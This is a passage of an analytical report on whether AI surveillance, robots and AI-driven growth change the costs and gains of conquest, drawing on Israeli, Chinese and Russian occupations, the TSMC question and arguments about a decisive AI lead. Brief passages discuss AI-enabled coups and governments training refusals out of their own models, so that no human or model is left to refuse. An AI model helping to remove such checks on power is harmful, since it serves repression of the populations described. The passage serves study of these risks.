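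That October, German police had to carry out the round-up of Denmark's Jews largely without Danish help. They caught fewer than 500, and more than 7,000 people escaped by boat to Sweden. In Paris the year before, French police had arrested about 13,000 Jews in two days. Denmark's Jews had time to reach the boats because most Danish police would not look for them, and some officers helped them escape. It also helped that a German diplomat had leaked the plan and that neutral Sweden was only a few kilometres away.

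## Could automated surveillance and policing replace occupation troops?

An occupier that used face recognition and software to sort intercepted phone calls would need less local help of the kind that most Danish police refused to give Germany in 1943. If it could also send soldiers home, the cost of holding the conquered country (*H*) would fall.

Israel, China and Russia already use automated surveillance and policing tools on populations they regard as a threat. The tools have made it much easier to find people, but none of the three has replaced most of its police or soldiers with them.

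### From a face to an arrest

An occupier hunting resisters has to identify people, track them, predict who will cause trouble, decide what to do about them, and arrest or punish them. Machines now help with all of these tasks, but with some more than others.

| Step | What machines do now | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Match a face, fingerprint or number plate to a file in seconds | Getting people into the database, often by stopping them; checking doubtful matches |
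| Track | Follow phones, cars and faces across a city; transcribe and translate calls | Installing and repairing equipment; following people who leave their phones at home |
| Predict | Rank people by their messages, contacts and movements | Choosing what counts as suspicious; finding out whether a prediction was right |
| Decide | Produce lists of suspects | Approving the list, at least formally |
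| Arrest or punish | Lock a turnstile, cut off a phone, kill from the air | Searching houses, making arrests, guarding and questioning prisoners |

Faster software can increase the demand for soldiers. War on the Rocks' *Will Israel's Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (2025) cites whistleblowers who said officers in the Gaza war took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets nominated by AI. At that pace, one officer could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift. If a team of ten soldiers can make three arrests a night, arresting all of them in one night would take 480 teams, or 4,800 soldiers.

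### The West Bank

Hebron is probably the most closely watched city in the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967. About 33,000 Palestinians there live under direct Israeli military control alongside some 850 Jewish settlers, according to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023). Since 2020, soldiers have used a phone app called Blue Wolf to search a database of Palestinians by face or identity card.

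In *Algorithmic State Violence* (2023), the anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend draws on interviews with residents and testimony from soldiers who had used the Blue Wolf app. She explains that before Blue Wolf, a soldier checking someone's identity had to call an operations room, which passed the question up through two other offices, and an answer took 20 to 30 minutes. The app immediately shows a colour indicating whether to detain the person (red), delay them (yellow) or let them go (green).

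Israeli officials described their goal as a "frictionless" occupation, in which most Palestinians would hardly notice the army. Dany Tirza, a retired general who now sells face-recognition equipment, told Goodfriend that biometrics were meant "to find the right people, and leave everyone else alone". But to build the database, soldiers stopped and photographed people they did not suspect of anything. Units competed to collect the most photographs, for rewards such as a movie night off base. One target was at least 1,500 matches a week, or about 50 for each soldier on every guard shift.

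Some of this work is temporary, since a finished database needs fewer new photographs. By 2022 a newer system, Red Wolf, was scanning faces at checkpoints and adding people to the database automatically. But the equipment needs ongoing maintenance. The army put cameras on the roof of one woman's house, and soldiers walk through her living room to restart them after a power cut. Once, when nobody was home, they broke the door off its hinges. When Amnesty published its findings, the army said it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

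The army also listens to Palestinians' phone calls. Its signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, used to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. After moving to Microsoft's cloud, it could store millions of calls a day from much of the population, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's investigation *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* found that the unit was training a large language model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. It was unclear whether the army had used the model.

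Smaller language models were already translating calls into Hebrew and identifying people who expressed anger at the occupation or used words that suggested "troublemaking". A commander could therefore choose suspects without knowing Arabic or waiting for a linguist. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that arrests had become much more frequent. A vague suspicion is often enough for six months' detention without charge, which the army can extend. Better information does not necessarily reduce mistakes here, because commanders can use it to lower the threshold for arrest.

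A newer system, Yanai, combines cameras, heat sensors, radar and drones, and alerts soldiers to unusual movement. The Palestinian Information Center, a partisan outlet relaying an Israeli report, says it helps human observers, who still decide how to respond.

None of this has allowed the army to shrink its garrison. Israel kept about 11 battalions in the West Bank before October 2023 and had 26 there in July 2026, according to two reports in The Jerusalem Post (2026; 2026). The increase is an imperfect test of surveillance, because much of it was a response to violence by settlers, whom the databases do not cover, and Israel might have needed even more troops without its cameras. A conqueror that sent no settlers would also have fewer people to guard.

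The violence also continued. In 2022, soon after the army introduced Blue Wolf, Israeli forces killed 167 Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and Palestinians killed 29 Israelis. It was the deadliest year there in almost two decades. Blue Wolf may have prevented other attacks, but Goodfriend could not have determined that from interviews.

### Xinjiang

China has gone furthest in connecting the steps from identification to detention. Xinjiang, in the country's north-west, has about 25 million people, nearly half of them Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app connected to the platform. It found that the platform flagged people who used more electricity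 than normal, left their registered area without permission or used a phone registered to someone else. Officers then received instructions through the app to investigate and enter more data.

In one week in June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. That same week, officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects, together about two-thirds of the list.

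Policing Xinjiang took an enormous number of people. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold studied Chinese job advertisements and found that Xinjiang advertised 100,680 security posts in the year to July 2017, about 13 times the earlier annual average. If the authorities filled them all, they added about four police and guards per thousand inhabitants, almost as many per thousand as the foreign force in Afghanistan had at its peak. Many of the recruits staffed thousands of small new police stations. The government also sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with local families, partly to report on them.

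Some of this labour may have been needed only at the start. When Associated Press reporters visited in 2021, the armoured vehicles, most of the razor wire and many of the cameras were gone, although people were still afraid to talk. Mass detention had apparently frightened the population enough for the state to relax its visible controls.

A foreign conqueror could not easily copy China's crackdown in Xinjiang. China had already governed the region for almost 70 years and had local officials, Uyghur-speaking police and millions of Han Chinese residents there. No neighbouring state was arming the Uyghurs.

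### Russian-occupied Ukraine

Russia had to build its controls during a war, in a country that had been independent for 30 years. It started with "filtration", a screening process at checkpoints and camps. Human Rights Watch described in 2022 how officials photographed and fingerprinted people, searched their phones and asked about their politics. Some people passed through in hours, while others waited for weeks. Researchers at Yale University identified 21 filtration sites in the Donetsk region alone.

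Occupation authorities have also taken over communications. In spring 2022, internet providers in Kherson began sending their traffic through a Russian network based in Crimea, where Russia could block or monitor it. Residents now need Russian passports for pensions, medical care and other services. In March 2025, Putin ordered Ukrainians without legal status in Russia, including residents of the annexed regions, to get it or leave by 10 September.

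Very little of this required AI. A soldier can search a phone by hand, but this takes time, and a careful owner will have deleted the incriminating messages. A language model could read everything on the phone in minutes and compare it with what the owner's friends had written, so future filtration could be faster and much more thorough.

Resistance has continued on a small scale. Partisans and Ukrainian agents have killed officials who worked for Russia, and residents of Kherson secretly reported Russian positions to Ukraine's army during the city's occupation. There has been no mass uprising, but surveillance is only one possible reason. Many of Russia's opponents had fled, and the army fighting at the front was never far away. Because those soldiers are there to fight the war, nobody can tell how many troops Russia would need to hold the territory once the fighting ended.

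### Does surveillance prevent unrest?

The best statistical evidence comes from inside China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched reports of local protests with government contracts for face recognition and found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. This makes its effect hard to measure, because the places with the most cameras are also those where people were already protesting.

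Economists used the weather to test whether face recognition discourages protest. People are more likely to protest when the weather is good, and local governments cannot control the weather. In areas that had bought more face recognition, good weather increased unrest by less than it did elsewhere. This suggests that the technology discourages protest, although governments that buy cameras may also tighten other controls at the same time.

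Surveillance also deters protest much more easily than armed resistance. A demonstration needs many people in a public place, and each of them can stay at home if the risk of being identified rises, while a bombing takes only a few people, who hide anyway. Chinese police also had the support of courts, prisons and a working local administration, but an invader may have destroyed the local equivalents or dismissed their staff.

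Evidence from foreign occupations is mixed. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015) that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where mobile phone coverage expanded. Phones let American forces intercept calls, but they also let Iraqis pass on tips more safely, so the effect may have depended partly on human informers.

By 2011 the United States had also collected biometric records on about 1.1 million Afghans, including roughly one in six men of fighting age, according to The New York Times. After hundreds of prisoners tunnelled out of a Kandahar jail that year, the records helped Afghan and foreign forces recapture about 35 of them. The records could help soldiers identify people, but they could not make those soldiers stay and fight, and the Taliban took the whole country in 2021.

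### Who could still refuse?

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this constraint by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They are mainly concerned with people seizing power in their own country, but the argument applies equally well to occupation. If software finds the suspects and machines arrest them, the occupier doesn't need local informers or local police, who might warn their neighbours.

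Security forces have sometimes changed history by refusing to attack protesters. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready, but local commanders did not order them to attack, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. A single refusal seldom matters, however, when a government can find someone else to give the order. In Beijing in the spring of 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the Chinese leadership replaced him, and the army killed at least hundreds of people.

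The people who refuse to help enforce an occupation are usually locals, as in Denmark in 1943 and Afghanistan in 2021, rather than the occupier's own soldiers, who have less sympathy with the population and more reason to fear it. Automation would therefore matter most where it replaced local collaborators.

So far, surveillance has supplemented informers more than it has replaced them. Veterans of Israel's Unit 8200 testified more than a decade ago that they had collected information about Palestinians' debts, illnesses and sexual orientation that could be used for blackmail. Intercepted calls can therefore help recruit new informers by revealing their secrets. Israel was still developing human sources in Gaza in late 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*.

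Suppliers can refuse as well. OpenAI turned down Unit 8200's request for direct access to its language model, although the Israeli army later bought access through Microsoft. In 2025, after press reports about the stored phone calls, Microsoft told Israel's defence ministry that it was suspending some services, CTech reported. But the army had other suppliers. It had already uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers for face recognition, according to leaked documents obtained by The Guardian.

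A state that owned its models and data centres could avoid this problem. Companies train commercial AI models to refuse some requests, but a government that controls a model can train the refusals out. The only people left who could refuse would be engineers, technicians and a few commanders. Each could do more damage by refusing than an ordinary policeman could, but they would be few enough for the government to choose carefully and watch closely.

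### The failure of the Gaza barrier

Before October 2023, Israel relied heavily on machines to contain Gaza. Its border barrier was about 40 miles long and 20 feet high, with sensors, remote-controlled machine guns and an underground concrete wall to block tunnels. Israel had spent about a billion dollars upgrading it in 2021, according to the American broadcaster PBS.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies broke through the Gaza border barrier in 114 places. By the Israeli army's count, reported by JNS, about 5,500 attackers entered Israel under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. They killed about 1,200 people. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* describes how drones and snipers quickly disabled the remote-controlled guns and surveillance equipment. Too few soldiers were nearby to make up for the loss, partly because half of those meant to be on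 duty were away for a Jewish holiday.

The sensors had picked up some warning signs. During the night, Israeli intelligence noticed that people in Gaza had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. According to The Jerusalem Post, Hamas had tested its plan a week earlier by blowing up a structural beam in the fence, and the army did not respond. According to DW, an Israeli official told reporters that Israeli planners had expected an invasion through at most eight points, while Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes.

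Better AI might have connected these signs, but its warnings would also have had to convince commanders who believed that Hamas did not want a war. Muhanad Seloom argues in War on the Rocks that surprise comes from organisational blind spots and deception, which faster data processing does not fix. Hamas also had years to study a fixed barrier from a territory where Israel had no permanent garrison. An occupier that patrolled inside the territory would give its enemies less freedom to prepare, but it would need the soldiers that the barrier was supposed to free up.

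Israel later planned to install dozens of the same remote-controlled gun towers in the West Bank, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*.

### False matches and evasion

Even very accurate software makes many mistakes when it searches a whole population. If a face-recognition system wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, a search through 3.5 million photographs would produce an average of 3.5 false matches. The right person's photograph will usually score highest if it is in the database, but if it isn't, a soldier may arrest a stranger. A Hebron activist told Goodfriend that Blue Wolf had identified a 13-year-old girl as a threat while she was on her way home from school, and that soldiers held her for five hours.

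Predicting who will resist is harder than recognising a face. Suppose 1 per cent of the 100,000 people in a district belong to the resistance, and the software correctly flags 90 per cent of them. Suppose also, as in the previous section's example, that every ten wrongful arrests drive one more person to join.

| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Resisters arrested | Innocent people arrested | New resisters created |
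|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 99 |
| 10% | 900 | 9,900 | 990 |

The arrests nearly destroy the movement at the lower error rate but make it slightly larger at the higher one. Lavender, the software that Israel used to select people to bomb in Gaza, had a known error rate of 10 per cent, according to +972 Magazine. Apparently this means that one in ten of the people it selected was a mistake, which is far fewer mistakes than wrongly selecting a tenth of the population. But Israel judged the software by its own idea of who belonged to a militant group, and the people killed could not contest their selection.

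People also change their behaviour once they know what the software detects. They can carry messages by hand, borrow a phone or cover a camera. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators wore masks and pulled down lamp posts that they suspected were used for surveillance. These tactics work best where surveillance has gaps. In Xinjiang, by contrast, borrowing a phone could itself lead to a police visit. A new conqueror's surveillance would probably have large gaps at first, when resistance is also likely to be best armed.

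### What capable robots would change

Robots that could search a house, hold a struggling suspect and guard a prison would remove the biggest remaining need for soldiers. Under the rule of 20 troops and police per thousand residents, occupying a country of 40 million takes 800,000 people. If each works 42 hours a week and a robot can work 21 hours a day, one robot does the work of three and a half people, so about 229,000 robots could replace them all. The occupier would also no longer need an army of 4 million to let its soldiers rotate home.

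At an assumed price of $50,000 each, the robots would cost about $11 billion. If resisters and breakdowns destroyed 1 per cent of them each day, replacements would cost about $42 billion a year. At 0.1 per cent a day, they would cost about $4 billion a year. Resisters would therefore have good reason to attack charging stations, repair shops and radio links, but destroying robots would not turn the occupier's public against the war as soldiers' deaths can.

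Robots could also help an occupier win collaborators. Germany could not protect informers around the clock in the occupied Soviet Union. A few robots in every village might do so, and more people might then risk giving information.

To replace occupation troops, robots would have to be much better than anything police forces use today. Existing machines can patrol, film and deliver supplies, and armed drones can kill. Arresting someone unharmed is harder, because the machine has to deal with locked doors, frightened families and a person who fights back. A government with drones but no capable police robots might be tempted to kill suspects instead of arresting them. It would lose any information they could have given, and it could not release people it had targeted by mistake.

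### Expelling or killing the population

An occupier that wants the land but not the people can avoid most of this work. It doesn't need to predict who will resist, because it treats everyone as an enemy, and it doesn't need to recruit informers or keep local police loyal.

In May 1944, about 32,000 Soviet security troops put more than 190,000 Crimean Tatars on trains to Central Asia and the Urals over three days. Tens of thousands died in exile. The operation used about one soldier for every six people, a far higher ratio than any normal occupation, but it took only about 96,000 soldier-days. An occupation force of 20 soldiers per thousand residents would have used that many in about 25 days. Azerbaijan needed even less effort in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, when nearly the whole Armenian population fled within days.

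Expelling part of a population can also suppress armed groups. In January 2025, Israel began an operation that displaced tens of thousands of Palestinians from three refugee camps in the northern West Bank. ACLED, which records political violence, found that the campaign significantly curbed local armed groups. The operation still required a large force of soldiers, border police and commandos, and three more battalions arrived later.

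Surveillance can contribute to expulsion more gradually. Amnesty International argues that Israel uses surveillance to help make life unbearable for Palestinians in areas it wants, so that they leave. The two Hebron women whose homes Goodfriend visited found the cameras intolerable, but neither indicated that she would leave because of them.

Automation would make mass expulsion or killing easier by reducing the number of people who had to take part. The Soviet operation needed 32,000 men to obey, whereas armed drones and robots might need only a small staff. But people who expect to lose their homes or their lives have little reason to surrender, so the conqueror might face a longer war. The conqueror would also lose the population's labour, and would need other countries to take in the people it expelled, or at least not to intervene.

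## What would a conqueror gain in an economy run by AI?

Wages make up more than half of national income in most rich countries, so a conqueror who lost the population's labour would lose much of the prize. If AI and robots did most of the work, the people would matter less to a conqueror, and the land, mines and machines would matter more. This would change *V*, the value of the prize in the first section's inequality. Scholars were debating *V* in modern economies long before they considered AI.

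### What Germany took from western Europe

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, examined five cases of foreign control over industrial societies, from the Japanese empire to the Soviet bloc, and found that ruthless conquerors could profit from them. People in an industrial economy live on wages and rations, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving. Liberman considers it a conservative estimate that a conquered economy is worth half as much to the conqueror as a committed ally.

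German-occupied France is the best-documented example. Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than it cost. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) puts the payments at about 37 per cent of French output in both 1941 and 1942, and 55.5 per cent in 1943. Over the whole occupation they came to 111 per cent of a pre-war year's output. The true annual shares were somewhat lower, because official output figures leave out a large black market. Liberman found that France supplied about half of what Germany took from occupied western Europe, and that the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway paid at higher rates.

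Foreign money covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's costs in the Second World War, as Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War*. That was a huge contribution, but the war still cost Germany far more than it brought in. Some earlier wars brought a better return. The indemnity France paid after its defeat in 1871 was four times Prussia's defence budget of the previous year, according to the historian Niall Ferguson's chapter *Understretch*.

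Liberman deliberately leaves out the cost of fighting and any punishment by other states, and accepts that conquest usually loses money once they are included. The book's evidence therefore bears on *V* and *H* (the cost of holding the prize), but not on the right side of the inequality. Its claim that profit depends on ruthlessness is also hard to disprove, because Liberman blames leniency for the two occupations that brought no significant profit, including Germany's in Belgium during the First World War.

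### Why a modern economy might be worth less

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that these cases are typical. Liberman could study only countries that had already lost, and a population that fights poorly may also resist poorly afterwards. Britain might have been much harder to exploit than France. The only case after 1945, the Soviet empire in eastern Europe, looks like a loss. By one RAND estimate, the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet output in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of that going to eastern Europe.

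Brooks mainly argues that conquering an advanced economy would now bring little even if nobody resisted. A car's engine, body and transmission may come from three countries, so an invader who takes one country might get the transmission factory but would have to find the other parts elsewhere. Foreign customers will look for a supplier outside the war zone. The most skilled people can often leave, and those who stay are hard to supervise because a foreign official can't tell whether a silent engineer is solving a problem or shirking. Investors will hesitate to pay for new products in a place where the ruler can confiscate anything.

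Rich countries can also buy what they want more easily than they can conquer it. Brooks cites Canada, where American companies owned a quarter of the 500 largest firms by 1989, and he put American willingness to conquer it at zero. But in 2025 Donald Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become the 51st state, even though American investment there had not disappeared. Economic interest evidently doesn't fully determine what a leader will ask for.

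There is little evidence for this side either. Brooks presents the argument as mostly deductive and says a strong test is impossible, because nobody has conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945. Nuclear weapons and American alliances could explain that just as well as supply chains. The argument also applies only to the most advanced economies. Iraq still captured Kuwait's oil fields when it seized the country in 1990, although the banks' money had already been moved out electronically.

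### Machines instead of workers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI as turning capital into labour, so that a country's power comes to depend more on its AI chips than on its population. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that design, analysis and other mental work will become very cheap while land, energy and physical resources stay scarce. Both are forecasts, and any conclusions about conquest drawn from them are conjecture.

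If they are right, Brooks's points about skilled people lose much of their force, because an occupier would rely on servers rather than on people who can emigrate or work slowly out of patriotism. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 45 goes to feed and house the workers and 15 to maintain the equipment. An occupier can take the remaining 40, about the rate Germany reached in France in 1941. If machines do all the work and their upkeep is 30, it can take 70. It could also leave the inhabitants with nothing without reducing production, so expelling them would cost it less than ever before.

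The points about supply chains remain, and some of the new wealth is easier to destroy or remove than a coal mine.

| Asset | Could an invader capture it in working order? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes, apart from landmines and pollution | Evidence from many wars |
| Oil and minerals | Yes, but defenders can wreck the wells and mines | Evidence from many wars |
| Power stations | Sometimes, though they may not run afterwards | Evidence from Ukraine |
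| Data centres | The building, perhaps; defenders can smash the chips in hours | Conjecture |
| AI models | Only if the owner fails to delete them | Conjecture |
| Advanced chip plants | Perhaps, but they need constant foreign supplies | Conjecture; nobody has captured one |

What a conqueror gains from seizing oilfields depends heavily on the defenders' preparations. When German troops reached the Soviet oilfields at Maikop in 1942, the retreating Soviets had wrecked the wells, and Germany got almost no oil from them. Japan seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies the same year and by 1943 had restored production to about three-quarters of its pre-war level. American submarines then sank many of the tankers carrying the oil to Japan.

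Even a poor army can make money from captured mines. In 2024, the M23 rebels captured Rubaya, a major source of the metal tantalum in eastern Congo, and United Nations experts estimated that the rebels made about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. The miners there dig largely by hand, so there was little machinery to break, whereas a modern refinery would be easier to damage.

Russia captured Europe's largest nuclear power station, at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, in March 2022 with its six reactors largely undamaged. All six had shut down by that September, and over the next three years the plant supplied no electricity to Russia's grid. Fighting repeatedly cut its power lines, many of its staff had left, and the destruction of a dam in 2023 drained the reservoir that supplied its cooling water. An invader hoping to run captured data centres on electricity from captured power stations would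 have the same problems.

AI models are a special case because a thief can copy them without an invasion, so hacking is more useful than military force to a state that wants a rival's software.

### Capturing Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those in most AI data centres. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. If an invasion succeeded and TSMC's factories there still worked, China would have the most valuable factories any army has ever captured.

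Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that China would gain little by seizing TSMC's chip plants in Taiwan, because the plants depend on foreign suppliers. The design software comes largely from the United States, many of the specialised chemicals from Japan, and the most important machines from the Dutch company ASML. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Pham and Scholten concede that China would have a reason to invade if TSMC could do everything itself. They contrast its plants with the oil, gas and farmland that Russia sought in Ukraine, which an army can simply take.

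Ruthlessness would be of limited use to a conqueror. An occupier might force TSMC's engineers to work, as Germany forced French workers to, but it could not force technicians in the Netherlands to send spare parts.

Nobody knows how long the plants would keep running, because no advanced chip plant has lost all its foreign suppliers at once. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced machines remotely, so those could stop on the first day. If the remote shutdown failed, or Chinese engineers got around it, the plants would still need electricity, pure gases and fresh chemicals within days or weeks, and replacement parts within months.

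Suppose, purely for illustration, that a machine runs for an average of six months before it needs a part that only ASML can supply. After *t* months, the share still working is

**e^(−t/6)**

About 61 per cent of the chipmaking machines would still work after three months and 14 per cent after a year. If engineers could repair half the failures with parts from broken machines, 37 per cent would still work after a year. Production would probably fall faster than the number of working machines, because each chip passes through many kinds of machine and a shortage of any one kind limits output.

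China may soon show how long advanced chipmaking machines can run without their manufacturer's support. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, puts the number of advanced ASML machines operating there at about 350. A bill attached to the US Senate's defence budget would ban further sales and stop ASML from servicing those machines. They are an older type than TSMC's best, but how quickly they failed would be good evidence of what an invader of Taiwan could expect.

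China might also capture the machines to copy them. The US government told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one of the company's extreme ultraviolet machines had reached China. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue that there are limits to what Chinese engineers could learn by taking one apart. Capable AI might loosen those limits by working out how to make the missing parts. But a country with AI that good could probably build its own chip plants at home, so it would be fighting a war only to save some time.

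### Destroying them instead

An attacker could gain from Taiwan's chip plants without making a chip in them. Suppose the United States and its allies install 100 units of AI chips a year, 70 of them from Taiwan, while China makes 20 of its own. If the Taiwanese plants stopped, they would get only 30. Their supply of new chips would fall from five times China's to 1.5 times, even though China's had not grown.

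But chips already in use would keep working, so the balance would shift more slowly than this suggests. If the allies start with 300 units of computing power and China with 60, then after two years without Taiwan the allies would have 360 instead of 500, and China would have 100. The allies' lead would fall from 5:1 to 3.6:1. New plants in the United States, Japan and Europe would slow the shift further, as would any sanctions that reduced China's production.

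Missiles or a blockade could stop the plants, so this motive explains an attack on Taiwan better than it explains a conquest. An attack would also be an expensive way for China to catch up in chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost China about 17 per cent of its output in the first year and the United States about 7 per cent. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that China would fall behind in almost everything except chips. A leader who thought that AI would soon determine which countries were most powerful might accept that.

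The defenders can also destroy the plants. In 2021 the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to wreck its own chip factories if China invaded. Destroying the factories would reduce *V* for an attacker who wanted to use them, but it would achieve the goal of one who mainly wanted to deprive the United States of chips.

### Reasons other than profit

China has claimed Taiwan since 1949, 38 years before the chipmaker TSMC was founded. Taiwan's chip plants may affect when China attacks or what it bombs, but China would still claim the island if every plant moved to Arizona.

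A war that makes a country poorer can still benefit its ruler. Ferguson argues that this helps explain why autocrats keep fighting unprofitable wars, since the people who pay for them have no vote. Hermann Göring, one of the most powerful Nazis, made a fortune from plunder while Germany spent far more on the war than it took. If AI reduces the number of soldiers and taxpayers a ruler needs, the gap between the ruler's interests and the country's could widen.

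Fear of a rival's growth is another motive. Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that war can result when a powerful state limits a weaker one's access to the resources it needs to grow, because it fears what the weaker state would do with its new strength. Japan in 1941 fits this pattern. The United States, which had supplied most of Japan's oil, stopped the supply, and within months Japan attacked to seize the East Indies.

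American restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China have a similar purpose, but they also weaken the deterrent that Pham and Scholten describe. The political scientist Dale Copeland, whom they cite, argues that trade discourages war only while leaders expect it to continue. China has something to lose by invading Taiwan as long as ASML services its chipmaking machines. If Washington ends the servicing before any invasion, it can no longer threaten to end it in response to one. The oil embargo on Japan is evidence that such restrictions can provoke an attack, but it is a single case, and China can make or buy far more of what it needs than Japan could.

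### Growing at home

Very fast growth could make conquest pointless. By Liberman's rule of thumb, a country that conquered an economy as large as its own would increase its resources by about half. A country growing at 2 per cent a year needs about 20 years to gain that much at home. At 30 per cent a year, a rate that some forecasters think AI could make possible, it needs about 18 months. Over a war as long as the one in Ukraine, its economy would more than triple without the country taking any land. It might even outgrow all its rivals, a possibility Tom Davidson has tried to model.

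Growth on that scale would eventually need more land and energy. A solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so the United States could generate all the electricity it now uses on about 0.5 per cent of its territory. If its demand doubled every two years, the panels would cover the whole country in about 15 years. Nobody knows whether growth could continue that long, or whether nuclear power or panels at sea would relieve the shortage. Small countries would run out of land much sooner, but they are the least able to conquer others. A large country could buy or lease sunny land abroad for far less than the cost of a war, if the owners agreed.

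## Could one state build a lead that no other could resist?

A country that outgrew all its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014) as enough for "complete world domination". Conquest requires much less. Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh with a lead over one weak opponent, even though several of Azerbaijan's neighbours could still have defeated it. To have a decisive strategic advantage, a country would also need to face almost no risk of nuclear retaliation and almost no harm from punishment by other states.

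### How a few months could be worth decades

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts at almost everything, to arrive soon after AGI. His argument has four steps:

1. AI learns to do AI research and goes from roughly human level to well beyond it within months.
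2. Its owner can then run the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, who fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.
3. Robot factories turn the designs into weapons in huge numbers, such as billions of drones.
4. Within years, armies without superintelligence are "hopelessly outclassed", and the leader can destroy even a rival's nuclear deterrent.

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years could be decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly. A lead's value is its length multiplied by the speed of progress. If a century of progress takes ten years, a one-year lead equals ten years of progress at the normal speed, and a three-month lead equals two and a half. For a three-month lead to equal 25 years, progress would have to be 100 times faster than normal.

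*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine". Its central idea is that a small lead grows by itself once AI does the research, because the better AI finds the next improvement sooner.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that very advanced AI might defeat anyone who had only today's systems, but they doubt that it would defeat a rival one step behind. If AI capability came in numbered levels, level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. A large gap may also be hard to open, because each further advance could take more resources than the last, while followers can train their models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means they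 can resist the most capable states. Followers might also turn to sabotage.

### The Gulf War as a measure of a 25-year lead

Aschenbrenner cites Iraq's defeat in 1991 as evidence that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can decide a war. He notes that the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He gives 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. The coalition figure is close to the number of American deaths alone, and about half of those came from accidents and other non-combat causes, so the fighting was even more one-sided than he suggests. The Iraqi death toll is much less certain, and some later estimates put it at only a few thousand.

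He is wrong that the coalition "barely matched" Iraq in numbers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study that the US Air Force commissioned after the war, estimated that Iraq had about 336,000 soldiers in and around Kuwait when the bombing began, and little more than 200,000 when the ground attack started 38 days later. The United States alone had more than 500,000 people in the region. The 100-hour figure also omits the 38 days of bombing, which destroyed many Iraqi tanks and led many soldiers to desert.

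The technology gap varied among Iraq's tanks. The best, the T-72, entered Soviet service in 1973, about 12 years before the American M1A1. Many of the others were 1950s designs.

Technology also explains only part of the result. Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's weapons were so deadly because the Iraqis made basic mistakes, such as piling sand in front of their tanks, which stopped no shells and showed gunners where to aim. American marines with 1960s tanks and thinly armoured vehicles also broke through with very few losses. Against a skilful army, the same technology would probably have achieved less. This weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison, although an AI that could plan and coordinate a campaign might supply some of the skill as well as the weapons.

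The coalition also needed time to use its advantage. American troops began arriving in Saudi Arabia in August 1990, and the ground attack started in late February. A three-month lead would have ended before the army was ready.

### Wonder weapons

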